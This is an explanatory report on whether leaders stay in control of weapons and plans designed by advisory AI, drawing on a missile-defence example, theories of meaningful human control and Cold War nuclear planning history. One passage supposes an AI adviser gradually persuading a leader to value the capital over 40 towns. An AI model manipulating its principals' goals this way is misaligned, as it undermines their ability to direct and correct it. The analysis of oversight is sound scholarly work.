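# Can a political leader stay in control of tools designed by an AI adviser?

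## How does a leader come to wield tools that an AI designed?

Heads of government and military commanders spend much of their working lives approving things that other people designed, such as missile programmes and war plans. The law gives these leaders the right to approve or reject the designs, and they rely on engineers, officers and civil servants to have done the work properly.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now do part of that design work. They write software, draft plans and compare courses of action. In this report, an *advisory AI* is an AI system that recommends, plans or designs for a leader but has no legal power to decide. A *tool* is anything the leader uses to act on the world, including weapons, the programs that run them, surveillance systems and war plans.

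Problems start when an advisory AI designs a tool and the leader has no way to judge the design. The leader still has to approve it, but whether they are still in control depends a good deal on what happens before the design reaches them, and on who understood it by then.

### From aim to action

A head of government might want protection from a neighbour whose missiles can reach the capital. The country has radars and interceptors (missiles that destroy other missiles in flight), but it lacks a program that can assign interceptors to incoming targets quickly enough. An advisory AI writes one, and some weeks later the leader receives a test report and a two-page summary to sign.

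The leader states an aim, the advisory AI turns it into a design, officials test the design and summarise the results, the leader approves, and the tool acts. Ordinary staff work follows much the same sequence. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on service in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community and divides staff work into five stages: a requirement arises, an agency assigns it to someone, that person analyses the problem, the analysis becomes a paper or a decision brief, and staff follow the decision through. An advisory AI can do the analysis and produce the paper in a single step.

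A leader states an aim in ordinary language, which leaves a lot open. "Protect us from the missiles", for example, does not settle who comes first when interceptors run short. The leader's wording also affects the AI's answer. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". A small public example came from South Korea in October 2026, when President Lee Jae Myung posted an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his view on whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that the opposition lawmaker Na Kyung-won then put the issue to Gemini too and got a warning that the president's justification could threaten the agencies' political neutrality.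 Na accused Lee of framing the question to get the answer he wanted.

Turning the aim into a design means making decisions that the aim leaves open, and some of those decisions are political. Suppose one missile is heading for the capital and another for a border town. Three interceptors remain, each with an independent 80 percent chance of a hit. A standard way to write the program is to give every place a weight and minimise the expected loss, which is the sum of each place's weight multiplied by the chance that its missile gets through. If the program sends two interceptors to defend the capital and one to defend the town, the capital faces a 4 percent risk and the town a 20 percent risk. If it sends all three to defend the capital, the capital's risk falls to 0.8 percent, but the town is undefended.

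If the town has a weight of 1 and the capital a weight of *V*, the expected loss is 0.04*V* + 0.2 under the split defence and 0.008*V* + 1 when the capital gets everything. Giving the capital everything produces the smaller expected loss when *V* exceeds 25. The value of *V* in the code therefore determines whether the town has any defence. Most voters would think the head of government should make that decision, but here the head of government may not know that *V* exists.

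Officials then run the program against simulated attacks, count how many missiles it stops, and summarise the results in two pages. The neighbour's real attack may differ from the ones the officials chose to simulate. The officials also choose what goes into the summary, and they could easily leave out a weight of 25 in a table of parameters.

A finished document can carry an error up the chain of command, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) shows, relaying a CNN report based on four anonymous sources. Earlier in 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because an intelligence report wrongly placed components for nuclear weapons on board. The report's author had prepared it with the help of AI, but to the commanders it looked like any other report. The Straits Times attributes the misidentification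 to an analyst, while House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), in a letter to President Donald Trump, attribute it to the chatbot that the analyst used. According to the letter, officials discovered the chatbot's part in the report only when the interception was already in preparation. That was still in time, which counts in favour of the people in the chain.

The leader then approves the program. By this point, the leader can usually only sign, refuse or send it back, and refusing carries its own risk when there are missiles across the border. After signing, the leader takes no further part. An attack may last minutes, and the program will assign interceptors without anyone's input about the border town.

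### How it works, whether it works, what else it does

A leader can be ignorant of a tool in three ways, only one of which is old and mostly harmless.

Most leaders have never known how their tools work. A president can command a force armed with ballistic missiles without understanding the missiles' guidance equations. This was tolerable because someone further down did understand them, and the leader could call that person in to explain.

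A leader can know *whether* a tool works without understanding how it works. If the interceptor program stops nine in ten missiles in honest and varied trials, that is good evidence that it stops missiles, whoever or whatever wrote it. But the evidence is weaker if the real attack differs from the trials. A program tuned to salvos of twenty missiles may do badly against two hundred, or against decoys that nobody thought to simulate.

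Another question is *what else* the tool does. The interceptor program might treat an airliner on an unusual course as a target. It might hold back interceptors for the capital, as in the example above, or send radar data to a contractor's servers. It could do any of these and still score very well at stopping missiles. A trial covers only the side effects that someone thought to test for, and there is no complete list of those worth testing, so a leader can have a long, accurate test report and still know very little about what else the tool does.

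These kinds of knowledge depend on one another. An engineer who understands how a program works can often predict what it will do in untested circumstances. Governments have usually relied on this, since officials a few levels below the leader understood the program even when the leader did not. If an AI designs the program and no official can follow the design, the leader still reads a summary and signs off as before, but can no longer call in an official who understands how the program works.

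### Human experts and AI advisers

Leaders have always depended on experts, who can be obscure, overconfident and wrong. A head of government who signs a physicist's summary understands no more of the underlying work than one who signs a summary of an AI's work. Human and AI advisers differ mostly in the circumstances around them, and several of these differences are a matter of degree.

The most obvious reason is speed. An advisory AI can deliver a new version of the interceptor program overnight, while proper trials may take a month, so officials must either delay the new version or shorten the trials. Canter, who favours automating much staff work, sees a related danger in automating it unevenly, because teams that depend on each other fall out of step when some work far faster than others. A hurried official is also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation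 without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

Protecting a country from missiles takes rocket engineering, software, intelligence about the neighbour, the law of war and a budget. Human specialists in these fields have to meet, and they argue, sometimes in front of the leader. A general-purpose model can cover all these fields and deliver one coherent proposal. The leader gets a better-organised proposal but no longer hears those arguments, which were often a non-expert's best clue that something was in doubt.

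The same model can also do several jobs at once, which is fairly new. In the 1990s the American military used an AI program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool only to organise the transport of people and supplies. Today's foundation models have broad training, and customers adapt them to many purposes. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) lists precision targeting, war-gaming, the generation of strategies, maintenance forecasts and logistics among the military uses of AI that have developed since these models arrived. In the missile-defence case, one model might write the program, invent the simulated attacks and draft the two-page summary. If the model has a blind spot about decoys, the program mishandles them, the trials contain none, and the summary leaves them out. Three departments then appear to agree, when one model produced all three pieces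 of work.

Similarly, ten copies of one model reviewing a design share a single training, whereas ten engineers would bring different educations and some professional rivalry. The copies can still disagree. Han cites two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who have pointed out that chatbots can respond differently to identical questions. If anything, this makes the leader's position more awkward, because copies may disagree by chance and may agree because they share a mistake.

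Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, describes a partial remedy from her own academic work. When an answer is important and hard to get, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as she would ask several people with different backgrounds. This is harder for a government choosing software for its air defences. Mishra and colleagues observe that a few large companies dominate the supply of advanced models and that governments increasingly depend on them. A ministry will also be reluctant to show its secret interceptor program to a foreign model.

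The most important difference is that few people may be able to follow an AI's work. A leader can ask a human expert for reasons and then ask a second expert whether those reasons are any good. Bryson argues that when a chatbot cites a source, the citation is no reason to believe the answer came from that source. Anyone can still check whether the source supports the claim, and she thinks institutions should set aside resources for doing so, but this doesn't show how the chatbot arrived at it. With software, the obstacle is more often the amount there is to review. A competent programmer can read any page of the interceptor program, but reading all of it and working out how the parts behave together under attack may take longer than the government is willing to wait. Future designs may also rest on methods that no reviewer has seen before.

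### What leaders and commanders have reported

Leaders already consult these systems, and a few have said so. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI "quite often", if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes examples of his questions, such as what others have done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. After critics objected, his spokesperson said he did not put sensitive information into the tools, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*.

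Two months later Major General William Taylor, who commanded the American Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "chat and I" had become "really close lately". DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* explains that "chat" is slang for a generative AI chatbot. U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025) shows that he named no product, and that his remark was about leadership and personal decisions that affect his organisation, with no mention of battlefield choices. Elsewhere in the session he said that his forces regularly used AI to predict supply needs, help with intelligence and write weekly reports.

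In the case closest to a decision about war, Trump spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025, according to press reports cited by House Judiciary Committee Democrats. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok predicted that many would celebrate. A few weeks later Trump ordered the operation that captured Maduro. The timing is suggestive, but The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation. Grok's reported role was to forecast public opinion, which is very different from designing a weapon.

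There is less evidence about AI as a designer. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations autonomously, which is close to having an AI build the test range. AI-written code is common enough that a Pentagon instruction covers it. Yet Canter, writing in September 2026, found that Pentagon staff officers were doing essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956, making charts, writing papers, giving briefings and coordinating between offices. Automating that work was still mainly a proposal.

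As of early December 2026, no public report describes a head of government who gave an aim to an advisory AI, received a finished weapon or control program, and approved it when no official could follow the design. Nor does any describe such a tool doing something its leader would have forbidden. But governments keep weapons programmes secret, and leaders can be just as guarded about their advisers. When reporters aboard Air Force One asked Trump in September 2026 how he used AI, he answered, by Han's account, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

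## What would it mean for the leader to be in control?

In the missile-defence example, the leader exercises *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, by signing for the interceptor program. When soldiers say that a commander controls a unit, they often mean little more than that the commander has the authority to direct it. Engineers use "control" to mean that a machine's output follows the operator's input. The leader has control in the soldiers' sense, but this doesn't guarantee that the country's defences will do what the leader wants.

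### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then attain them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count. The definition is meant to fit governments as well as machines.

On this definition, control depends on which goal the leader sets. With three interceptors left against two missiles, the program can be fairly sure of saving the capital. If the goal is to stop both missiles, its best chance is only 77 percent (96 percent for the capital times 80 percent for the town), and it has no chance if it sends all three interceptors to defend the capital. Chin and colleagues set no general threshold for reliability, so whether 77 percent amounts to control depends on what people can reasonably expect of an air defence.

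They argue that control has four requirements. The leader must be able to set and reset goals. Suppose refugees fill the border town and the leader now wants it defended. An official who knows about *V*, the capital's weight relative to the town's, can lower it in an afternoon. If nobody knows about *V*, the leader has to ask the advisory AI for a new version and wait for trials. Chin and colleagues warn that people who have paid a lot for an AI system may put off changing its goals because of the cost.

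Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The missile defence has two loops. The program reads the radar, assigns interceptors and launches them within seconds, while the leader reads reports, decides and gives orders over weeks. A decision-maker needs a good model of what they are steering, and the leader's model of the program is a two-page summary. If the summary leaves out *V*, the leader's loop fails at the sensing step, even though the program's loop works perfectly.

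The third requirement, variety of response, comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who held that a system must have enough different responses to counter the disturbances it meets. A defence that can shoot down any one missile may still fail against 1,000 at once. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety). The interceptors could defend the town, but they won't if the program never assigns any to it.

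Finally, the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. The program minimises expected loss, which serves the leader's aims only if the leader would accept the weights it uses. Officials could impose a rule that no town may go undefended, but this also rules out some responses. If the leader does think the capital matters 100 times as much as the town, the rule raises the expected loss from 1.8 to 4.2. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between alignment and variety.

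A leader can lose control at one level and keep it at another. If a delivery company loses control of one truck, it can send another and the parcels still arrive. A leader may have no say over which interceptor meets which missile and still control whether the capital survives. Chin and colleagues think that nobody has ever had control at every level, and that nobody needs it.

This is reassuring as long as the lower levels contain only details. But Chin and colleagues accept that the level of a decision depends on who is looking at it. *V* may be a detail to a programmer but not to people in the border town.

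Their formal version of the definition has a related problem. It uses a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control of a goal if a system for which *f* returns "yes" is available to them. By this formula, the leader arguably controls whether the town has a defence, because a program with *V* set at 20 would provide one. But the leader has never heard of *V* and so doesn't know to ask for that program, which makes it available only in a very weak sense.

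### Tracking and tracing

Another account of control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and diplomats agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control" before agreeing on what the phrase meant. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lawyers still dispute the concept, although writers on the subject largely accept that putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough.

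In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they adapted from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under the influence of a powerful drug doesn't respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the mechanism is not their own.

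The *tracking condition* is that a system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery lie between the human and the effect. It must therefore also respond to the relevant facts. The interceptor program would have to tell an airliner from a missile, and change its assignments if the government later had good reasons to protect the town.

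The *tracing condition* requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world. The second is that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards this person because of those effects and the person's own role.

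It matters that one person has to satisfy both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one in this case satisfies both requirements, even though no one has lied or misused anything. The same could easily happen with the interceptor program if the contractor knows it handles decoys badly but the head of government, who will answer for the result, believes it handles them well.

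A program can also meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the program adjusts correctly whenever the leader's priorities change, and long trials have demonstrated this, but no human can say what else it might do in a war. It meets the tracking condition, at least for the priorities covered by the trials, but fails the tracing condition. Suppose instead that the country has an older program with priority for the capital built into the hardware. The chief engineer understands it completely and accepts responsibility for it. The leader wants the town defended but has no other program to use. This program meets the tracing condition but does not track the leader's reasons.

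A system can be under meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, without the head of government controlling it. They require that the system track the reasons of some relevant human, who may be a designer or a legislator. If that human is an engineer at the contractor, a missile defence could be under meaningful human control while the leader has no control over it. For the leader to be in control, the relevant reasons have to include the leader's own, and the leader has to be able to question and overrule the person who understands the system. Even then, the system may serve bad ends, because the reasons it tracks may be bad.

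Writers also disagree about when control is needed. An attack may be over in minutes, so the leader's reasons have to be built into the program beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that commanders will understand autonomous weapons well enough without better training. Eggert (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, objects that having control before a weapon is active doesn't show that control is unnecessary afterwards. But she treats missile defence as the main exception to the general opposition to autonomous weapons, because speed is essential there.

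### Had the leader wanted something different

These accounts suggest a simple test of control: whether the outcome would have changed to match if the leader had wanted something different. The tracking condition already contains this idea, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain with "if it were the case" statements borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* puts it in terms of whether a system's behaviour can covary with its controllers' reasons and goals.

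In the missile-defence example, a leader who thinks the capital matters 10 times as much as the town should get a split defence, and one who thinks it matters 30 times as much should get all three interceptors defending the capital. If the program assigns all three to the capital either way, because *V* is fixed at 40 and nobody has asked the leader how much the capital matters, the leader fails the test. That holds even if the leader happens to favour the capital and is happy with the result.

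The table applies the test and the two accounts to four variants of the case.

| Variant | Setting and achieving goals (Chin and colleagues) | Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Had the leader wanted something different |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool obeys, but the AI chose the menu of options | Control over the choice, less over the range | The tool tracks only reasons that the menu allows for; tracing leads to whoever set the menu | Pass for wishes on the menu, fail for the rest |
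| The tool obeys except in one rare circumstance | Control, if the tool is still reliable enough for the goal | Depends on what causes the exception and whether anyone could know of it | Fail in that circumstance |
| The leader could refuse but never would | The power to refuse adds nothing in practice | The tool may respond to reasons, but the approval does not | Depends on why the leader never refuses |
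| The adviser shaped what the leader wants | Control, unless the new goal defeats a higher one | The tool tracks wishes that may not be the leader's own | Pass |

Suppose the AI offers three programs, and all of them leave the town undefended when interceptors run short. The leader picks one and gets exactly what it promises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case in which a captain makes a man called Jim choose which prisoner will die, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, who designed the choice. The leader is better placed than Jim because a leader can ask for a fourth program, but only a leader who suspects that something is missing will ask. Responsibility is also harder to trace when an AI wrote the options, because it has to be traced to a human, perhaps the official who requested three options and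 passed them on. Chin and colleagues point out that an AI can also find options that nobody had thought of.

Any tool fails occasionally, and neither account requires perfection. The reason for a failure matters more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An interceptor program that identifies missiles by the direction they come from would have the same fault, and could work well until the neighbour fired from the sea. An error's rarity in trials can also be misleading. An error that affects only salvos of more than 200 missiles may appear in one trial in a thousand, but it will appear in the war if the neighbour is planning such a salvo. In Chin and colleagues' terms, an ordinary weakness of this kind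 is a lack of variety, but if someone planted it to serve their own ends, it is a failure of alignment.

**A leader can be in control without ever refusing a proposal.** Every proposal so far may have been acceptable. The leader still passes the test if they would have refused a bad one, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns how the actual decision-making mechanism is disposed to respond and doesn't require a history of refusals. A leader who would sign anything does not pass. Simpson, writing in the same volume as Eggert, imagines a ship's operator who must hold down a button while a defensive gun engages 1,000 targets in five seconds. The operator's approval is legally necessary, but Simpson doubts that the operator is responsible for the strikes. A head of government has more than five seconds, but may face missiles across the border, a program that every department has certified,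 and no alternative to it. If no defect in the program would lead the leader to refuse, signing gives them no control over it, though they may still have some through the original aim, provided that the AI followed it.

Over several months, the AI persuades the leader that the capital is worth 40 border towns. The program then does exactly what the leader wants, so it passes the counterfactual test. That result seems wrong, or at least too quick, because the test starts from what the leader wants and doesn't account for how the leader came to want it.

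Chin and colleagues' account covers some of these cases. If the leader's higher goal is to hold the country together, and abandoning border towns will break it apart, then the new goal defeats the higher one and the leader has lost control. The account doesn't cover cases in which the AI has reshaped the higher goals too. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be one's own handles such cases better, because it excludes manipulation and indoctrination. But good advisers also change leaders' minds. A general who shows the leader casualty estimates has shaped what the leader wants, and nobody would call that a loss of control. The difference presumably depends on whether the leader would still hold the view after learning how the adviser produced it. That is hard to establish for a human adviser, and harder for an AI adviser that the leader can consult at any hour with nobody else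 present.

A leader who fails the counterfactual test over something important is not in control of that thing. Passing the test doesn't establish control, because it shows only that the tool follows the leader's wishes.

### Does control require understanding?

There is a serious argument that a leader doesn't need to understand a tool's design to control it. A prime minister can command a nuclear submarine without being able to build one or even follow a description of its reactor, and nobody thinks the submarine is out of control for that reason. It is hard to see why a program written by an AI should be different. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about a truck driver, who didn't design the brakes and can only check them, use them and report a fault.

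The tracing condition gives this argument some support. It requires only that someone, not necessarily the leader, be in a position to understand what a system can do and what effects it may have. This is less demanding than knowing how the system works inside.

But other people had provided a good deal of assurance about the submarine. Engineers had calculated the stresses on the hull, inspectors had checked the welds, and a crew that would drown if the calculations were wrong had taken it to sea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an airline pilot who similarly relies on the skill and good will of engineers, inspectors and mechanics. The pilot is responsible for checking that the aircraft will allow them to do what they ought to do, or for having others inspect it on their behalf, and the designers are responsible for not making such checks unduly difficult. All these people would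 also have to answer for their mistakes. If nobody can follow an AI's design, some of these people are missing.

Those who think a leader can control a tool without understanding it have a good reply: verification can provide assurance instead. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that we need to trust a delegate less when the result is easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof or formally verified code. If officials could check everything that mattered about the interceptor program, it would make little difference who wrote it or whether anyone could explain how it worked.

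Simpson goes further, citing AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that baffled expert commentators and later looked decisive. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Simpson expects military AI to produce plans of the same kind, which commanders will be unable to assess on their merits. They will have to go by the system's general record, and the institutions that tested and approved the system will be responsible for that record. Simpson concludes that commanders have a duty to follow the system if the military knows it does better than they do.

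This is a strong argument for using such systems, but it does not show that the commander is still in control. By Simpson's own account, a commander who has confirmed that the system suits the situation has little left to do but accept its recommendation. Insofar as any human still controls how to fight, that control has passed to the institutions that approved the system. The commander may still control the objective and whether to fight at all.

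A record of success also doesn't show what the system was designed to maximise. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin of victory, which doesn't matter in a board game. In war, as Simpson recognises, the choice of what to maximise matters a great deal. An unusual plan will often move danger from some soldiers to others, who may never find out. As in the border town example, a leader can have excellent evidence that a system wins without knowing whose lives its plans would sacrifice. Success in training is also weaker evidence because a real enemy adapts.

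The best argument for understanding a design is therefore that it sometimes let people warn the leader about problems that no test had covered. Often it didn't, and leaders didn't always listen to the warnings they got. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched on a cold morning in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger that its rubber seals would fail at low temperatures. As Chin and colleagues recount, NASA's managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule and launched anyway, and the whole crew died.

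The submarine argument is right that leaders don't need to understand their tools to control them. But while they can still change or refuse a tool's design, they need reliable knowledge of what the tool will do, including anything they would forbid. If nobody understands the tool, that knowledge would have to come from tests and proofs, or from well-founded trust in the adviser.

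## How did earlier leaders handle weapons and plans they could not evaluate?

Before AI advisers, someone in or near the government could usually evaluate the weapons and war plans that the leader couldn't. Whether this helped depended on how much that person could see and whether the leader heard from them in time.

### The American nuclear war plan

The right to order an American nuclear attack has belonged to the president since Harry Truman held the office, but for most of the Cold War, presidents had much less say over what the attack would consist of.

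By 1960 several commands had their own overlapping lists of targets, and Dwight Eisenhower agreed to replace them with a Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. A new staff would write it at the Nebraska headquarters of the air force's Strategic Air Command. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, objected that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, would find it very hard to review a plan that another agency had created. Strategic Air Command was given the job partly because of its computers. But according to a navy memo from October 1960, released by the National Security Archive, computers were doing less than 5 percent of the targeting work when the staff was already well into writing the plan.

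Eisenhower had worried about the scale of such an attack since at least November 1958, when officials briefed him on a hypothetical war in which the United States hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He asked for a study of alternatives, which recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets. In February 1960 he accepted this as the basis for planning, with at least a 75 percent chance of delivering a weapon to each target.

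A percentage like this largely determines how big the attack will be. If each weapon has an independent 75 percent chance of arriving, one weapon per target meets Eisenhower's standard. Two weapons raise the chance to 94 percent, and a planner who wants 97 percent needs three. Burke complained that the planners wanted 97 percent for 202 of their aim points. The planners also had to achieve a 90 percent chance of severe damage to nuclear targets. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, later said that lowering this figure to 70 percent would halve the forces required, while raising it to 99 percent would double them. These technical-looking percentages played much the same role as *V*, the capital's weight in the missile-defence program, and a president could easily approve the plan without learning how much depended on them.

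In November 1960 Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Nebraska with two assistants. Kistiakowsky was a chemist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, so he could follow the calculations. General Thomas Power, who ran both Strategic Air Command and the planning staff, cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter from Eisenhower that gave him roughly the authority of the secretary of defence.

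Kistiakowsky found that the damage criteria might be producing "overkill" and creating a need for more weapons. The planners counted only blast damage, not fire or radiation. They also used the same target list for a first strike and for retaliation, so in a retaliatory attack several weapons might hit airfields that enemy bombers had already left. Kistiakowsky still thought the plan was the best that could be expected and should go into effect.

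Eisenhower told an aide that the findings "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He had commanded the Allied invasion of Europe, so his difficulty hardly came from a lack of military experience. Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the standard history of these events, describes Eisenhower coming to suspect that the plan was a means of generating demands for weapons. But the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary approved the plan in early December, when Eisenhower had only weeks left in office. His defence secretary passed Kistiakowsky's report to the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, the day John F. Kennedy took office.

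Kennedy received his formal briefing on the plan, now called SIOP-62, that September. Sagan (1987) got most of the text declassified and published it in *SIOP-62*. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), planners cut more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, which they covered with 1,060 aim points. With enough warning, 2,244 bombers and missiles would carry 3,267 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The journalist Fred Kaplan later reported an official estimate of 285 million deaths.

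The nuclear war plan had 14 options, but they differed only in how long the forces had had to prepare. The briefers told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". He could order the forces to spare some countries or categories of target, but the briefers warned that this would involve "grave risks", and nobody could quickly rework the plan once an attack had begun. Their reasons were that fallout from strikes on military targets would kill many millions even if no weapon was aimed at a city, and that a country under nuclear attack might not manage a complicated response. Kennedy had no easy way to judge these reasons.

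Other people did challenge the plan. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had asked Power whether the United States could leave China out if China wasn't fighting. Power reportedly hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan". The National Security Archive's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) records that a few days before Kennedy's briefing, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, had proposed a much smaller surprise attack on the Soviet Union's intercontinental forces. His proposal was grim, but it showed that someone outside the planning staff could design an alternative.

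Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed for more choice and got some fairly soon. SIOP-63, with five main options, came into force in August 1962, about eighteen months after he first visited the planners. One insider later called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". Two of them were supposed to avoid cities, but Burr (2007) finds in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that the high damage requirements survived and that the planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

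These were still the basic options when Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had their first briefing in January 1969. According to Burr (2005), *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, in 1971 the smallest option would have used about 3,200 weapons and the largest about 4,200. Nixon could choose any of the five, but he wanted one he could plausibly threaten to use in a crisis over, say, Berlin or the Middle East.

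Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command in March 1970 to learn more. The commander reported that the briefings had gone well and that "certain aspects of the SIOP" were "deliberately" not discussed. Kissinger was one of the most powerful officials in Washington, but he seems to have had nothing like Kistiakowsky's letter.

Nixon signed NSDM-242, the directive ordering limited nuclear options, in January 1974, five years after his first briefing. A revised plan came into force in early 1976, after he had resigned. Kissinger found many of the draft options "too timid" to persuade an enemy to stop, according to a 1974 memo quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*.

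The revised plan may have lacked choices that several presidents had asked for and believed they had. In the mid-1980s a Pentagon official named Frank Miller assembled a group of civilian analysts and obtained targeting data that civilians had not seen before. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) recounts that the group found the planners had created no limited options and no real way of sparing cities. With the defence secretary's support, the group wrote new instructions that required both. The documents are still secret, so this account relies on Miller's own recollections, and it conflicts with Burr's earlier work, which dates the first limited options to the late 1970s or early 1980s.

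General Lee Butler took over Strategic Air Command in January 1991. He had helped set the policy behind the plan, but in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* he recalls that nobody had ever let him see all of it. He examined every one of its 12,500 targets, which took three years. He found that the planners were still counting only blast damage, 30 years after Kistiakowsky had objected to it. By the time Butler retired in 1994, the list was down to 3,000.

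Butler deserves only part of the credit. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, published early in his command, describes a two-year review by Pentagon civilians that had already eliminated at least 1,000 targets. It puts the original total at about 8,500, well below Butler's figure. The Cold War was also ending, and about 1,000 of the eliminated targets were in eastern European countries that were no longer enemies. So it's hard to know how many targets a careful review would have cut in 1970.

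Secrecy only partly explains why civilians deferred to the military. Hunt Friend and Weiner (2022) studied disputes between American civilians and the military over nuclear strategy, cyber operations and special forces. They found that civilians deferred even when they had their own competing analysis, and concluded that deference is partly a choice. Nixon's behavior fits this conclusion quite well. When Kissinger raised the war plan again in July 1970 and asked for a study, Nixon showed little enthusiasm.

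### Churchill and Lindemann

Winston Churchill completely trusted his scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and old friend who became Lord Cherwell in 1941. Lindemann ran a small statistical office that turned other departments' figures into short notes for the prime minister.

On 30 March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill a note on what British bombers could do to German towns. He estimated from German raids on Britain that a ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. An average bomber would drop about 40 tons before it was lost, and Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Lindemann assumed that half their bombs, or 200,000 tons, would land on built-up areas in Germany's 58 largest towns. This was enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless, and the towns had about 22 million inhabitants. He thought losing their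 homes would do more than anything else to break people's morale.

Churchill could check the multiplication in Lindemann's note, but he could not easily judge the assumptions it used. Henry Tizard, a chemist who had led the committee behind Britain's radar defences, wrote to Lindemann that the note was misleading and might lead the government to the wrong decision. Tizard expected about 7,000 bombers instead of the note's 10,000, with only a quarter of their bombs hitting the target. Patrick Blackett, a physicist working for the navy, spotted another mistake. Lindemann had in effect assumed that every bomber built by mid-1943 would have dropped all its bombs by then, even bombers that had just left the factory.

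C. P. Snow, a novelist and former government scientist, made the dispute famous in *Science and Government* (1961). By his account, Tizard thought Lindemann's estimate of the destruction was five times too high, Blackett thought six, and the survey after the war showed it had been ten times too high. Lindemann replied to Tizard that he had only meant to show that bombing could do a great deal of damage. By this time Lindemann saw Churchill constantly, while Tizard had no regular access to him.

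Snow concluded that a government should never have one scientist, however able, in a position of power among people who know no science, because none of them can tell when the scientist is wrong.

Historians have objected to much in Snow's story. The air force was ordered to concentrate on German towns on 14 February, more than six weeks before Lindemann's note, so the note can't have started the policy. The official historians, Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, thought it still mattered because it supported the bombing campaign when other services were asking for the aircraft. The government also sought another opinion from a judge, John Singleton, who reported in May and was cautiously hopeful about bombing. Tizard doubted that bombing could be decisive on the scale and timetable Lindemann had in mind, but he did not reject it altogether.

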